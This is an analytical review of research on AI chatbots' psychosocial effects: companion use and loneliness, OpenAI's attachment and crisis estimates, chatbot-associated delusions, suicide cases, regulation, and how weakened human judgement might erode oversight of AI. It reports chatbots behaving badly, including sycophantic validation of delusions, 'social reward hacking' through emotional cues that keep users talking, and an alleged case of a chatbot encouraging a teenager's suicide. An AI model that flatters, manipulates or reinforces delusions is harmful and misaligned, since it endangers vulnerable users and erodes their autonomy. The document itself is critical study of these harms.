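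The researchers focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, meaning people who were among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Even among roughly 6,000 of these users, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier for emotional signals. The signals appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. In a separate survey with 4,076 responses, a minority of both heavy and ordinary users considered ChatGPT a friend.

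This concentration makes harm hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by one point on a four-point scale in ten of every 1,000 users and doesn't affect the others. The average would rise by only 0.01 points, which almost any study would miss, even though ten people are much worse off.

Phang and colleagues also followed the heavy users over time. Emotional signals mostly stayed level or declined, but in a small group they increased. The data can't show whether the chatbot or a life event, such as a divorce, caused the increase.

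*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the accompanying trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

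Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. The study had no group that went without ChatGPT, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Participants who spent more time using it ended up lonelier and more dependent, with less social contact and more problematic use. People usually cite this result, but the researchers didn't assign how much time participants spent with the chatbot. Phang and colleagues found that participants who had less social contact at the start went on to use it slightly more.

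They also found that longer use was associated with a loss of social contact, and that people who started with little contact used the chatbot for longer, yet tended to gain contact over the month. Regression to the mean probably explains part of that gain. Someone who fills in the first questionnaire during a week with unusually little company will tend to report more company a month later, whatever she does in between.

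For the same amount of use, people with a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. This comparison is hard to interpret because voice also led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice against 4.4 with text. Someone who spent five minutes a day with the engaging voice was therefore below the average for that group, while someone who spent five minutes with text was above it. Matching people on time means comparing different kinds of people, which undoes some of the benefit of assigning them at random.

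Among heavier users, impersonal conversations, such as asking for advice or explanations, were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones, contrary to the usual picture of dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions rather than affection, and could lose confidence in their own decisions. If so, the result is as relevant to the earlier discussion of offloading as it is to emotional dependence.

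Bengio and colleagues cite the trial as evidence of a link between "heavy use of AI companions" and loneliness. The participants used ChatGPT, and 72 per cent had never used a companion chatbot. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, less than half of what the widower spends. Dependence scores were also low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the researchers first measured them, after the first week. The trial may therefore be weak evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

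### Experiments that found relief or no effect

De Freitas and colleagues tested how a single conversation affects loneliness. They randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Others chatted with an AI that posed as a human. The researchers built the chatbot on a version of GPT-3. They measured loneliness just before and after the session, on a scale of up to 100.

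| Activity | People | Loneliness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| AI that they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion reduced loneliness about as much as another person did, but that person was a stranger from the same online labour market rather than a friend. The people who did nothing had to sit for 15 minutes without devices, company or pets, which made them lonelier, so comparing the chatbot with that group makes it look more effective than it was. Loneliness also fell in the YouTube group, but the fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

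De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people but excluded about half for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question. The results held when they ignored that question. Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so lonely people who would benefit from it might be put off.

In a longer experiment, the researchers aimed to have 400 people talk to a companion every day for a week and another 400 go without. They report that the daily conversations consistently reduced loneliness over the week. About 23 per cent of the chatbot group dropped out, and people who found the companion unhelpful may have been more likely to leave. Hermann, a marketing scholar, told the journalist Chana Schoenberger that the research was rigorous evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness", and "momentary" accurately describes the 15-minute result.

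Guingrich and Graziano ran a three-week study of the companion app Replika. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either using the app or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after the first and second weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third.

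The trial, with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, could easily have missed a modest effect. It had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. By comparison, loneliness fell by about 0.25 standard deviations after 15 minutes with De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern, but the reported effects were mostly positive. Participants' social health scores did not change to match, so they may have felt a benefit that didn't extend to their social lives.

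Bengio and colleagues cite this trial as finding no measurable effect on "emotional dependence or social health". The claim about social health is accurate, but Guingrich and Graziano did not use a scale of emotional dependence. They asked people four weeks later whether they had carried on, and 22 per cent of the Replika group had, compared with 62 per cent of the word game group. This is good evidence that most of the people paid to try Replika did not form a habit of using it. But continued use doesn't measure craving or distress, and it would be wrong to infer from these figures that 62 per cent of the word game group were emotionally dependent on the game.

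### Why the results differ

| Study | Chatbot | Length | Who decided how much people used it? | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Companion apps | One survey | Users | Other users | Slightly higher with longer sessions |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 28 days | Researchers set a minimum | Other versions of ChatGPT | Slightly lower overall, higher with more use |
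| De Freitas and colleagues | Purpose-built companion | 15 minutes | Researchers | A person, YouTube or nothing | Lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Purpose-built companion | 7 days | Researchers | No chatbot | Lower |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | 21 days | Researchers set a minimum | Word games | No significant difference |

All of these results could be true of the same person. Suppose a student moves to a new city and scores 50 out of 100 for loneliness. Chatting with a companion each evening lowers her score to 43, but by morning it is back at 50. Researchers who question her right after a chat will find that it helps, while those who survey her every Sunday morning will find no effect. Her flatmate, who has plenty of friends and doesn't use the app, scores 30, so a survey of the two of them will link the app with loneliness. If the student later gives up a weekly quiz night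 to stay in and chat, her score might rise to 55 over a year, but none of these studies lasted long enough to detect such a change.

Who takes part also affects a trial's results. People who join for money mostly weren't looking for an artificial friend, and they may treat ten minutes with Replika as a chore. The more worrying users are those who install it late at night after a break-up, and researchers could hardly assign anyone to that situation. Trials therefore probably understate both how much comfort companions give the people who want them and how strongly those people come to depend on them.

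*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), from which Bengio and colleagues take their definition of a companion, tries to account for some of these differences by examining together how intensively people use a companion, how much they confide in it and how much support they have from other people. This is more informative than asking whether companions are good or bad for users on average. But it can't replace random assignment, since people may confide more in a chatbot because they have little support.

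### How OpenAI arrived at 0.15 per cent

The best-known figure on emotional attachment comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI used a taxonomy to separate healthy engagement from worrying use, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. From real conversations, it estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". OpenAI also gives 0.15 per cent as the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, but this is a separate measure.

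Applying 0.15 per cent to 700 million weekly users gives 1.05 million people, but this figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

Even a low rate of false alarms could inflate this count, as it could Sharma and colleagues' count of severe cases. Suppose that 700,000 of the 700 million users are worryingly attached, and that the system finds 80 per cent of them, or 560,000. Suppose it also wrongly flags seven in every 10,000 of the other users, which adds about 490,000. The total would be about 1.05 million, which matches the published share, but nearly half of those people would have been wrongly flagged, and the system would have missed 140,000 users who are worryingly attached. OpenAI has not published the error rates needed to tell how closely this example resembles its own case.

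Even a perfect count would not settle the main questions, which are whether ChatGPT caused the attachment, whether the people concerned had anyone else to talk to, and how long the attachment lasted. If different people showed signs each week, far more than a million would do so over a year, most of them briefly. If the same people did so every week, the yearly total would be smaller, but their problem would be more serious.

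Bengio and colleagues present the figure as evidence that some users have developed, or risk developing, "pathological emotional dependence". OpenAI's own wording is milder. Its taxonomy includes harm to the rest of a person's life, which goes beyond fondness, but an automated label on a week's conversations is much weaker evidence than a diagnosis.

We can also infer little about companion apps from this figure. Most of the 700 million people who use ChatGPT in a given week want something like a recipe or help with an email. The share could be many times higher among users of an app made solely for friendship or romance.

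### Access to the data

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimate, and problems like this are behind Bengio and colleagues' complaint about access to data. Companies can see which users talk until four in the morning, have stopped mentioning friends, or came back after deleting the app. Academics mostly have to ask people, who may not remember or may be embarrassed.

The existing studies depended on various kinds of permission. For the main analysis by Phang and colleagues, software labelled the conversations and no one read them. This protected users' privacy, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can check the labels against a sample of the conversations. OpenAI did publish its classifier instructions, so other researchers can apply them to their own sets of conversations. Four of the 11 authors on the trial paper by Fang and colleagues worked at OpenAI, which supplied specially configured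 accounts for the trial.

The operator of Cleverbot, an older chatbot, agreed to give De Freitas and colleagues real conversations. Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their trial to ask participants for permission to collect their chats, so that knowing about the request wouldn't change what they wrote. Asking for consent is the fairest method, but people with the most intimate conversations may be the least willing to share them.

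Full access would also compromise users' privacy, since a man who tells a chatbot about his affair has not agreed to let a university read about it. A reasonable compromise might let approved researchers run their own analyses on a company's computers and take away only totals. They could then at least find out how many people use a companion for more than two hours a day, and what happens to those people over the following year.

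### The "small share" in the executive summary

The executive summary of the 2026 report says that companion apps have tens of millions of users, "a small share of whom" show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. None of the studies above measured that share, although the wording suggests a measurement.

Fang and colleagues found that loneliness rose gradually with time spent on ChatGPT, but this finding doesn't show what percentage of people were affected. Phang and colleagues found a small group of users who were distinguished by their emotional conversations. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent is for attachment. All three studied ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

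Liu and colleagues surveyed companion users and found that 39 per cent fit one of the three profiles with high loneliness. The survey doesn't show how lonely these people were before they used companions, so the number of users whom companions have made lonelier could be tiny or quite large.

The section's key information box describes the evidence as early and mixed, and attributes the pattern to frequent users in some studies. The summary, which may be all a minister reads, omits these qualifications.

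### Research from 2026

More recent studies examine longer use and more committed users. *Living with AI Companions* (September 2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is how the student who gives up her quiz night would be harmed, and it would explain how chatting with a companion could help in the evening but hurt over a year. As with Gerlich's analysis of offloading, though, the cause may run the other way, since people whose friendships are already fading may turn to a companion and stay with it.

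*The AI Amplifier Effect* (March 2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, for better or worse. A contented woman might enjoy flirting with her AI companion as she would enjoy a novel, while a man who already believes that nobody could love him might find more reason to stop looking for love.

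The idea fits the contrast Liu and colleagues describe between fulfilled and lonely users. But interviews aren't a good way to test it, because contented people may describe everything in their lives more cheerfully, including their chatbots. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* also warns that interviews and surveys rely on people's faulty memories and can miss long-term effects.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial offers a little evidence against amplification. They classed 31 of the Replika users as psychologically vulnerable, based on factors such as loneliness and low self-esteem, and these users did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the other 47. The groups were small, and three weeks may be too short for a spiral to develop.

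### Designing companions differently

Bengio and colleagues mention calls for research on "socioaffective alignment", or how an AI system behaves towards a user over many interactions. Developers usually judge a chatbot by whether it completes a task or gives a reply people like. Phang and colleagues explain that a socioaffectively aligned system would also have to fit the user's relationships and psychological needs as these change.

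It is meant to prevent "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot uses emotional cues to win approval or attention at the user's expense. Suppose the widower says goodnight and the character replies that it will be lonely without him. He may be touched and stay for another half hour. A developer who looks only at ratings and time spent would count the reply as a success.

Not all emotional influence is bad. Phang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that encourages a discouraged learner to keep practising a language. It influences what she wants to do that evening, but it helps her towards a goal she set herself. A developer can't always tell this kind of encouragement from manipulation by reading one conversation, and the harm from manipulation may appear only after months.

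OpenAI has trained a version of GPT-5 to point people towards human company when they seem too attached. If a user says they prefer the model to real people, it is supposed to answer kindly and remind them what friends can offer. The company estimates that this cut undesirable replies in such conversations by about 80 per cent. On a test of deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50 to 97 per cent.

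These figures measure the chatbot's replies and don't show how users respond to them. A user told that he deserves human connection may ring his brother, or he may feel rebuffed and switch to an app that flatters him. Only a study that follows users could show which happens. Even the clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

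Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as a person uses it more, and encourage them to see other people. Their own results suggest that doing this crudely could backfire. Among heavy users, those with the neutral, professional voice had less social contact and more problematic use than those with text. Sudden changes to Replika also upset some users, so a company that makes a companion colder overnight may hurt the people it wants to protect.

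### What the rules require

California's Senate Bill 243 came into force in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and they must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

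These duties do little about dependence. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they were talking to an AI still felt less lonely afterwards, so a reminder that a companion is artificial probably won't stop people from becoming attached to it. Three hours is also a long interval. Among the adults Liu and colleagues surveyed, 78 per cent had sessions of half an hour or less, and only about 1 per cent had sessions of more than four hours. Teenagers may well talk for longer, but a teenager who opens an app 20 times a day for ten minutes could be dependent on it without ever seeing the reminder.

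An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

China's internet regulator went further in its draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing addiction. Providers would have to assess users' dependence and intervene in serious cases, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

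This targets dependence much more directly, but a provider can assess a user's dependence only by monitoring what may be his most private conversations. The provider would also face OpenAI's problem with false alarms, and each mistake could do the user more harm, because it might lead the provider to interrupt a harmless friendship. The widower's hour every evening would never trigger the two-hour reminder, so someone, or more likely some software, would have to judge from his messages whether he was finding comfort or had become dependent.

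From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but they won't have to report anything about loneliness or dependence.

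## Chatbots and existing mental illness

Mental illness can reduce people's autonomy by distorting what they believe or by stopping them from acting on their values. A hotel receptionist may resign from a job she loves because she falsely believes that her colleagues are spying on her. A man in a manic episode may spend a weekend giving away the money he had saved for his children, and be horrified when he recovers.

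This is the indirect route to a loss of autonomy that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. Few doubt that psychosis or mania can damage autonomy, but it is uncertain what chatbots contribute to these conditions.

Newspapers often call the problem "AI psychosis". According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" because most reported cases involve delusions rather than other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations. A delusion is a belief that doesn't change when the evidence goes against it.

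### How a delusion might grow in conversation

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's errors. A *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and reinforce.

Suppose the receptionist notices that two colleagues stop talking when she walks in. She has few people to confide in, and she tends to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, as many people with psychosis do. She asks a chatbot whether they were talking about her. The chatbot is sycophantic and tells her that her suspicion makes sense.

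She takes this as the opinion of a well-informed outsider, although the chatbot has only her side of the story. She sounds more certain in her next message, and because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its answer goes a little further than the last one. Her colleagues have been planning her birthday party and could have told her so, but she avoids them and starts to spend her evenings with the chatbot.

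*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) found a similar progression in about 15 reported cases. People often began by using a chatbot for practical tasks and gradually became fixated. Some believed they had received a spiritual revelation, some that the AI was conscious or divine, and some that it loved them. Features that let a chatbot remember earlier conversations seemed to strengthen these beliefs.

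A chatbot can continue the conversation indefinitely, whereas a friend would probably get tired of the subject, disagree or call the receptionist's sister. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) mentions a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who reportedly spent more than 300 hours in such conversations.

### Evidence for the loop

Dohnány and colleagues describe many parts of their proposal as speculative. They tested it by having two copies of the model GPT-4o-mini discuss a worrying event at work. One played an employee with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot whose manner ranged from inquisitive to paranoid. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased the other's.

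This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid user. It is much weaker evidence about patients, because the "employee" was also a language model and may have been adapting to the conversation in the same way.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 users' real conversations with chatbots. According to a summary by Augustin and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and over 45 per cent of all messages contained delusional content. Conversations were more likely to continue when the chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest.

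These figures are consistent with the middle of the loop, where the chatbot agrees and the user keeps talking to it. But the research has no comparison group of people who brought equally strange ideas to a chatbot and then lost interest. The most deluded users may have drawn the most agreement from the chatbot and also been the least likely to stop, whatever it told them.

The claim that agreement strengthens a belief has better support outside psychiatry. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received approval for their part in a quarrel were surer that they were right than people who received criticism. However, the participants were ordinary volunteers, and the result may not extend to delusions. Researchers could not ethically test that by assigning paranoid patients to a chatbot that agrees with them.

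### Which comes first

Bengio and colleagues rely on *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) for their statement that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. In that study, 3,843 Chinese adolescents answered questions in the spring and autumn of 2022 about depression, anxiety and dependence on AI, such as whether they had tried to cut down and failed.

The researchers used a cross-lagged model, which tests whether pupils' scores on one measure in spring predict their scores on another in autumn, among pupils who had the same spring score on that other measure. The associations below are in standard deviations.

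| Spring score | Autumn score | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (not significant) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (not significant) |

Among pupils who were equally dependent on AI in spring, those who were one standard deviation more depressed tended to be about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent by autumn. Using AI to escape problems or avoid being alone appeared to explain part of the link, but using it for entertainment or information did not.

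Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now. That may have been fair in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so in spring the pupils can only have been thinking of older products, such as voice assistants. A girl's distress at being without Siri is weak evidence of how confiding in a chatbot all night would affect her. The study also measured dependence rather than hours of use, and it did not cover delusions or mania.

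More recent research also casts some doubt on the idea that dependence leads to distress. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* found, over three rounds of questions, that more dependent students were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and so had slightly less anxiety. The researchers don't conclude that dependence protects anyone. Their dependence scale may have partly picked out students who were busy using AI for coursework.

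With psychosis, a single patient's history can show more clearly whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot only after his diagnosis, while he was on medication. The chatbot can't have caused the original delusion, but it might have made his recovery harder.

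### Where the figure of 490,000 comes from

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues multiply this by 700 million weekly users to get about 490,000 people.

Other writers get different totals from the same percentage. *An Echo Chamber of One* applies it to 800 million users and gets 560,000. With the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026, the total would be 630,000. The total rises only because the number of users does, since none of these calculations uses a new measurement of the percentage.

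The estimate includes people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, and many of them might have been just as ill without it. For example, a man who is already manic may ask ChatGPT to help him plan six new companies. The estimate would include him even if ChatGPT urged him to sleep and call his doctor.

To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have been ill anyway. Suppose one adult in 1,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, with or without chatbots. That would be 700,000 of 700 million people, more than OpenAI's estimate. The estimate would then be compatible with ChatGPT making some users worse, helping others or having no effect on most of them. The estimate also misses anyone who hides their symptoms or has stopped using ChatGPT.

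Bengio and colleagues interpret the figure cautiously, as a sign that a "non-negligible number" of vulnerable people use these systems. The figure supports that reading even if it is wrong by a factor of two. How chatbots reply to people in crisis therefore matters, whether or not chatbots cause crises.

### Chatbots built for therapy

Many people who need a therapist have to wait months for one, while chatbots are available at any hour. In a 2023 systematic review and meta-analysis, Li and colleagues combined 15 randomised trials of chatbots intended to improve mental health. On average, the chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.64 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups. A reduction of that size would take a person from the middle of a comparison group to having milder symptoms than about 74 per cent of it.

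The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 1.12, so the true average could be small or very large. The chatbots also reduced distress but did not significantly improve overall wellbeing. Most were older and more limited than ChatGPT.

Bengio and colleagues write that specialist chatbots can provide "small-to-moderate improvements" in managing depression. Their source is a feasibility trial of a guided chatbot for young people in Jordan. Such trials mainly test whether a larger trial would be practical, so this one gives only a rough idea of the benefit.

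*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a more directly relevant trial of a purpose-built chatbot that used generative AI. Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used the chatbot improved significantly more than those on a waiting list. This comparison is useful for someone whose real alternative is a waiting list, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist.

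These results also don't carry over to the receptionist. A chatbot can help a depressed man by encouraging him to go for a walk or question the thought that he is a failure, but someone with a delusion needs a chatbot that can recognize when warmth and encouragement would make things worse.

### Stigma and unsafe replies

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose models could safely replace therapists. They gave the models short descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with the person. The models, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama, expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. They also gave some inappropriate replies to messages like those a therapist might receive, including some that encouraged delusions.

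GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how today's models behave, but later tests have found related problems. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test with simulated users whose messages became more and more delusional. Models varied in how much they reinforced the delusions, and they did worse when a user only hinted at one. For example, a model may respond well to a man who says he is the Messiah, yet help him write a farewell letter to his employer if he says only that he has "more important work" to do. According to Psychiatric News, an evaluation that Shen and colleagues published in March 2026 found that ChatGPT also reinforced psychotic ideas.

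Most tests are much shorter than the conversations that worry psychiatrists. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that researchers should assess how a conversation develops, because people tend to drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Each reply in a long exchange might look harmless to a clinician who read it without the rest.

### Suicide

Some people have died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues cite press reports of such deaths and describe them as isolated. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes the death of a 14-year-old whose family alleges in a lawsuit that a chatbot encouraged him. A court can decide whether a company failed in its duty to one person, but individual cases can't show whether chatbots increase the number of suicides.

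Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a record of someone's last conversations with a chatbot can't show what would have happened without them. Dohnány and colleagues also cite users who said a chatbot had reduced their suicidal thoughts. Lists of deaths leave out any suicides that chatbots prevented.

Reliable replies matter partly because so many people have these conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people out of 800 million. In one evaluation that Bengio and colleagues cite, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused the most dangerous requests and answered the least risky questions. They differed on questions of intermediate risk, where a person's intentions are hardest to judge.

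### Cases and patient records from 2026

Bengio and colleagues found "no clear evidence" that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue, and noted a lack of systematic studies. Researchers have since collected many more cases and begun to search hospital records.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About half came from the people affected and the rest from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of all accounts mentioned social isolation, and four described a death by suicide.

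Thirty-two per cent of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. This may understate the true share, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, the share was 55 per cent.

Harm most often began between April and September 2025. The researchers note that OpenAI released its excessively sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI soon withdrew the update, and the support group began collecting accounts in August 2025, when people were likely to describe recent harm. Because the group asked for accounts of harm, the researchers draw no conclusions about how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

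Detailed case reports are hard to interpret for a different reason, because they tend to involve several possible causes at once. *Lost in Delusion* summarises the case of a 26-year-old woman who developed psychosis centred on "digitally resurrecting" a dead sibling through a chatbot. She had just gone 36 hours without sleep and had restarted stimulants. She relapsed three months after recovering, having stopped her antipsychotic medication and resumed using both the stimulants and the chatbot. In Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the chatbot supported a man's delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the doctors did not consider it the main cause of his illness.

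Fortune (2026) reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness in Denmark. They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism, and 38 patients, or about seven in every 10,000, for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The true number could be much higher, because records can miss chatbot use when psychiatrists don't ask about it. Mentions of harm rose over time, but people were also using chatbots more, and doctors had more reason to ask.

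A larger American study covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes AI-related psychosis as rare overall and most common among people in their first episode of psychosis. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these first-episode patients made up 61 per cent of the cases.

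Chatbots may contribute to some first episodes of psychosis. But psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when people also tend to use chatbots a lot. Doctors may also question new patients more thoroughly than those they have known for years, and people who have been ill before may be better at recognising a delusion or may take medication that protects them.

### Causing an illness and making it worse

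The report's statement about causes still holds. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The complaint that systematic studies are missing is now partly out of date, but none of the new studies compares similar patients who do and don't use chatbots.

Bengio and colleagues write that chatbots might amplify delusions in vulnerable people. Their phrase "no clear evidence" is not a claim that chatbots are probably safe for people with schizophrenia, though a minister could easily read it that way. The case that chatbots amplify delusions is stronger than the case that they make healthy people ill. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin and colleagues conclude that current evidence points to the reinforcement of delusions rather than new cases of schizophrenia. Some cases don't fit this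 pattern, including that of a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who became deluded while using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis.

Doctors don't need proof that chatbots cause harm before they ask patients about using them, since asking takes little effort. Østergaard goes further in Aarhus University's *New research* and argues that enough is known to call chatbot use risky for people with severe mental illness.

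Researchers could get better evidence from changes to the chatbots. If a company makes its model much less agreeable on a particular date, they could check whether relapses then fall among patients who use that model, compared with similar patients who use another. They would need the company's usage data and the patients' consent to link that data to their medical records.

Morrin and colleagues also propose "digital advance statements", in which a patient decides while well how a chatbot should respond if the illness returns. The man who gave away his savings might ask it to stop discussing investments and suggest calling his brother if he starts writing to it all night. Because he would set the limits himself, they would protect his autonomy as well as his health. He could still get around them during an episode by opening a new account.

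## The argument from individual effects to harm to society

Nearly all the research behind section 2.3.2 measures individuals, such as how many adenomas a doctor finds or how lonely a user feels. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless class the risk as systemic, and near the end of the section they raise the possibility of harm to society as a whole. They spend only a few sentences on it and don't set out the steps. To get from the individual findings to that conclusion, an argument would need something like these:

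1. Using AI weakens people's unaided judgement or makes them less ready to check its output.
2. This happens to many people at once and in similar ways, because they use a few similar systems.
3. Institutions rely on those people to notice errors and to oversee AI.
4. Better AI, new skills and institutional checks do not make up for the loss.
5. Society therefore becomes less able to oversee AI and correct mistakes, perhaps past a threshold.

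Evidence for one step of the argument gives little support to the next. For example, a country's people could lose most of their skill at mental arithmetic while its regulators still supervised banks as well as before.

### Many people making the same mistakes

The first premise has the most evidence. Polish doctors who had been using AI found fewer adenomas without it, Chinese pupils did worse in exams after they took up AI, and radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions. But other trials found that people learned more with AI, and few studies lasted more than a few months. Oversight also depends on particular skills, so falling maths scores among teenagers are weak evidence of whether a safety inspector can spot a faulty decision. The Polish colonoscopy study is more relevant, because its doctors have to overrule the AI when it is wrong, but it included only 19 of them.

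The second premise matters because people who make different mistakes can catch each other's. Suppose two doctors each miss ten of every 100 tumours, independently. If 100 patients with a tumour see both doctors, only about one goes home undiagnosed. If both doctors instead follow the same AI system and miss exactly the ten tumours it misses, ten patients go home undiagnosed. Neither doctor has become less accurate, so a study of individual doctors' accuracy would not detect the harm.

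Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, so it could plausibly lead many of them into the same mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment also showed that one slanted assistant can move many writers in the same direction. But people use the same chatbot very differently, as Shen and Tamkin observed among programmers. A shared fault is also easier to repair, though only after somebody notices it. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o for everyone, while nobody can correct a bad habit in 10,000 teachers at once.

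### Who notices the errors

Much of AI policy assumes that a competent person will be there to notice problems. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. However, *Unmitigated?*, a study of large companies by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reports that the EU has delayed its rules for these systems until December 2027 or later.

Institutions have other ways to find mistakes, however. A benefits office can re-examine a random sample of claims, count successful appeals, or ask why twice as many people are refused in one town as in the next. A country with 40 million chatbot users may also need only a few thousand people who can audit an AI system properly, and it could train them without AI even if everyone else had stopped practising the skills involved.

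That reply is good for the next few years but weaker over a generation, because auditors learn by doing junior work, and AI is taking over much of it.

### Losing influence without losing skill

Bengio and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that weaker decision-making skills could impair oversight. But skill is a fairly small part of that paper's argument, most of which would hold even if nobody's judgement declined.

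Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, and they give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought, which gives people influence even when nobody asks their opinion. A government that wants to evict 1,000 families illegally needs clerks to draw up the papers and police to enforce them, and some clerks or officers may refuse or tell a journalist. If AI does the paperwork and machines do the rest, the government no longer needs their cooperation.

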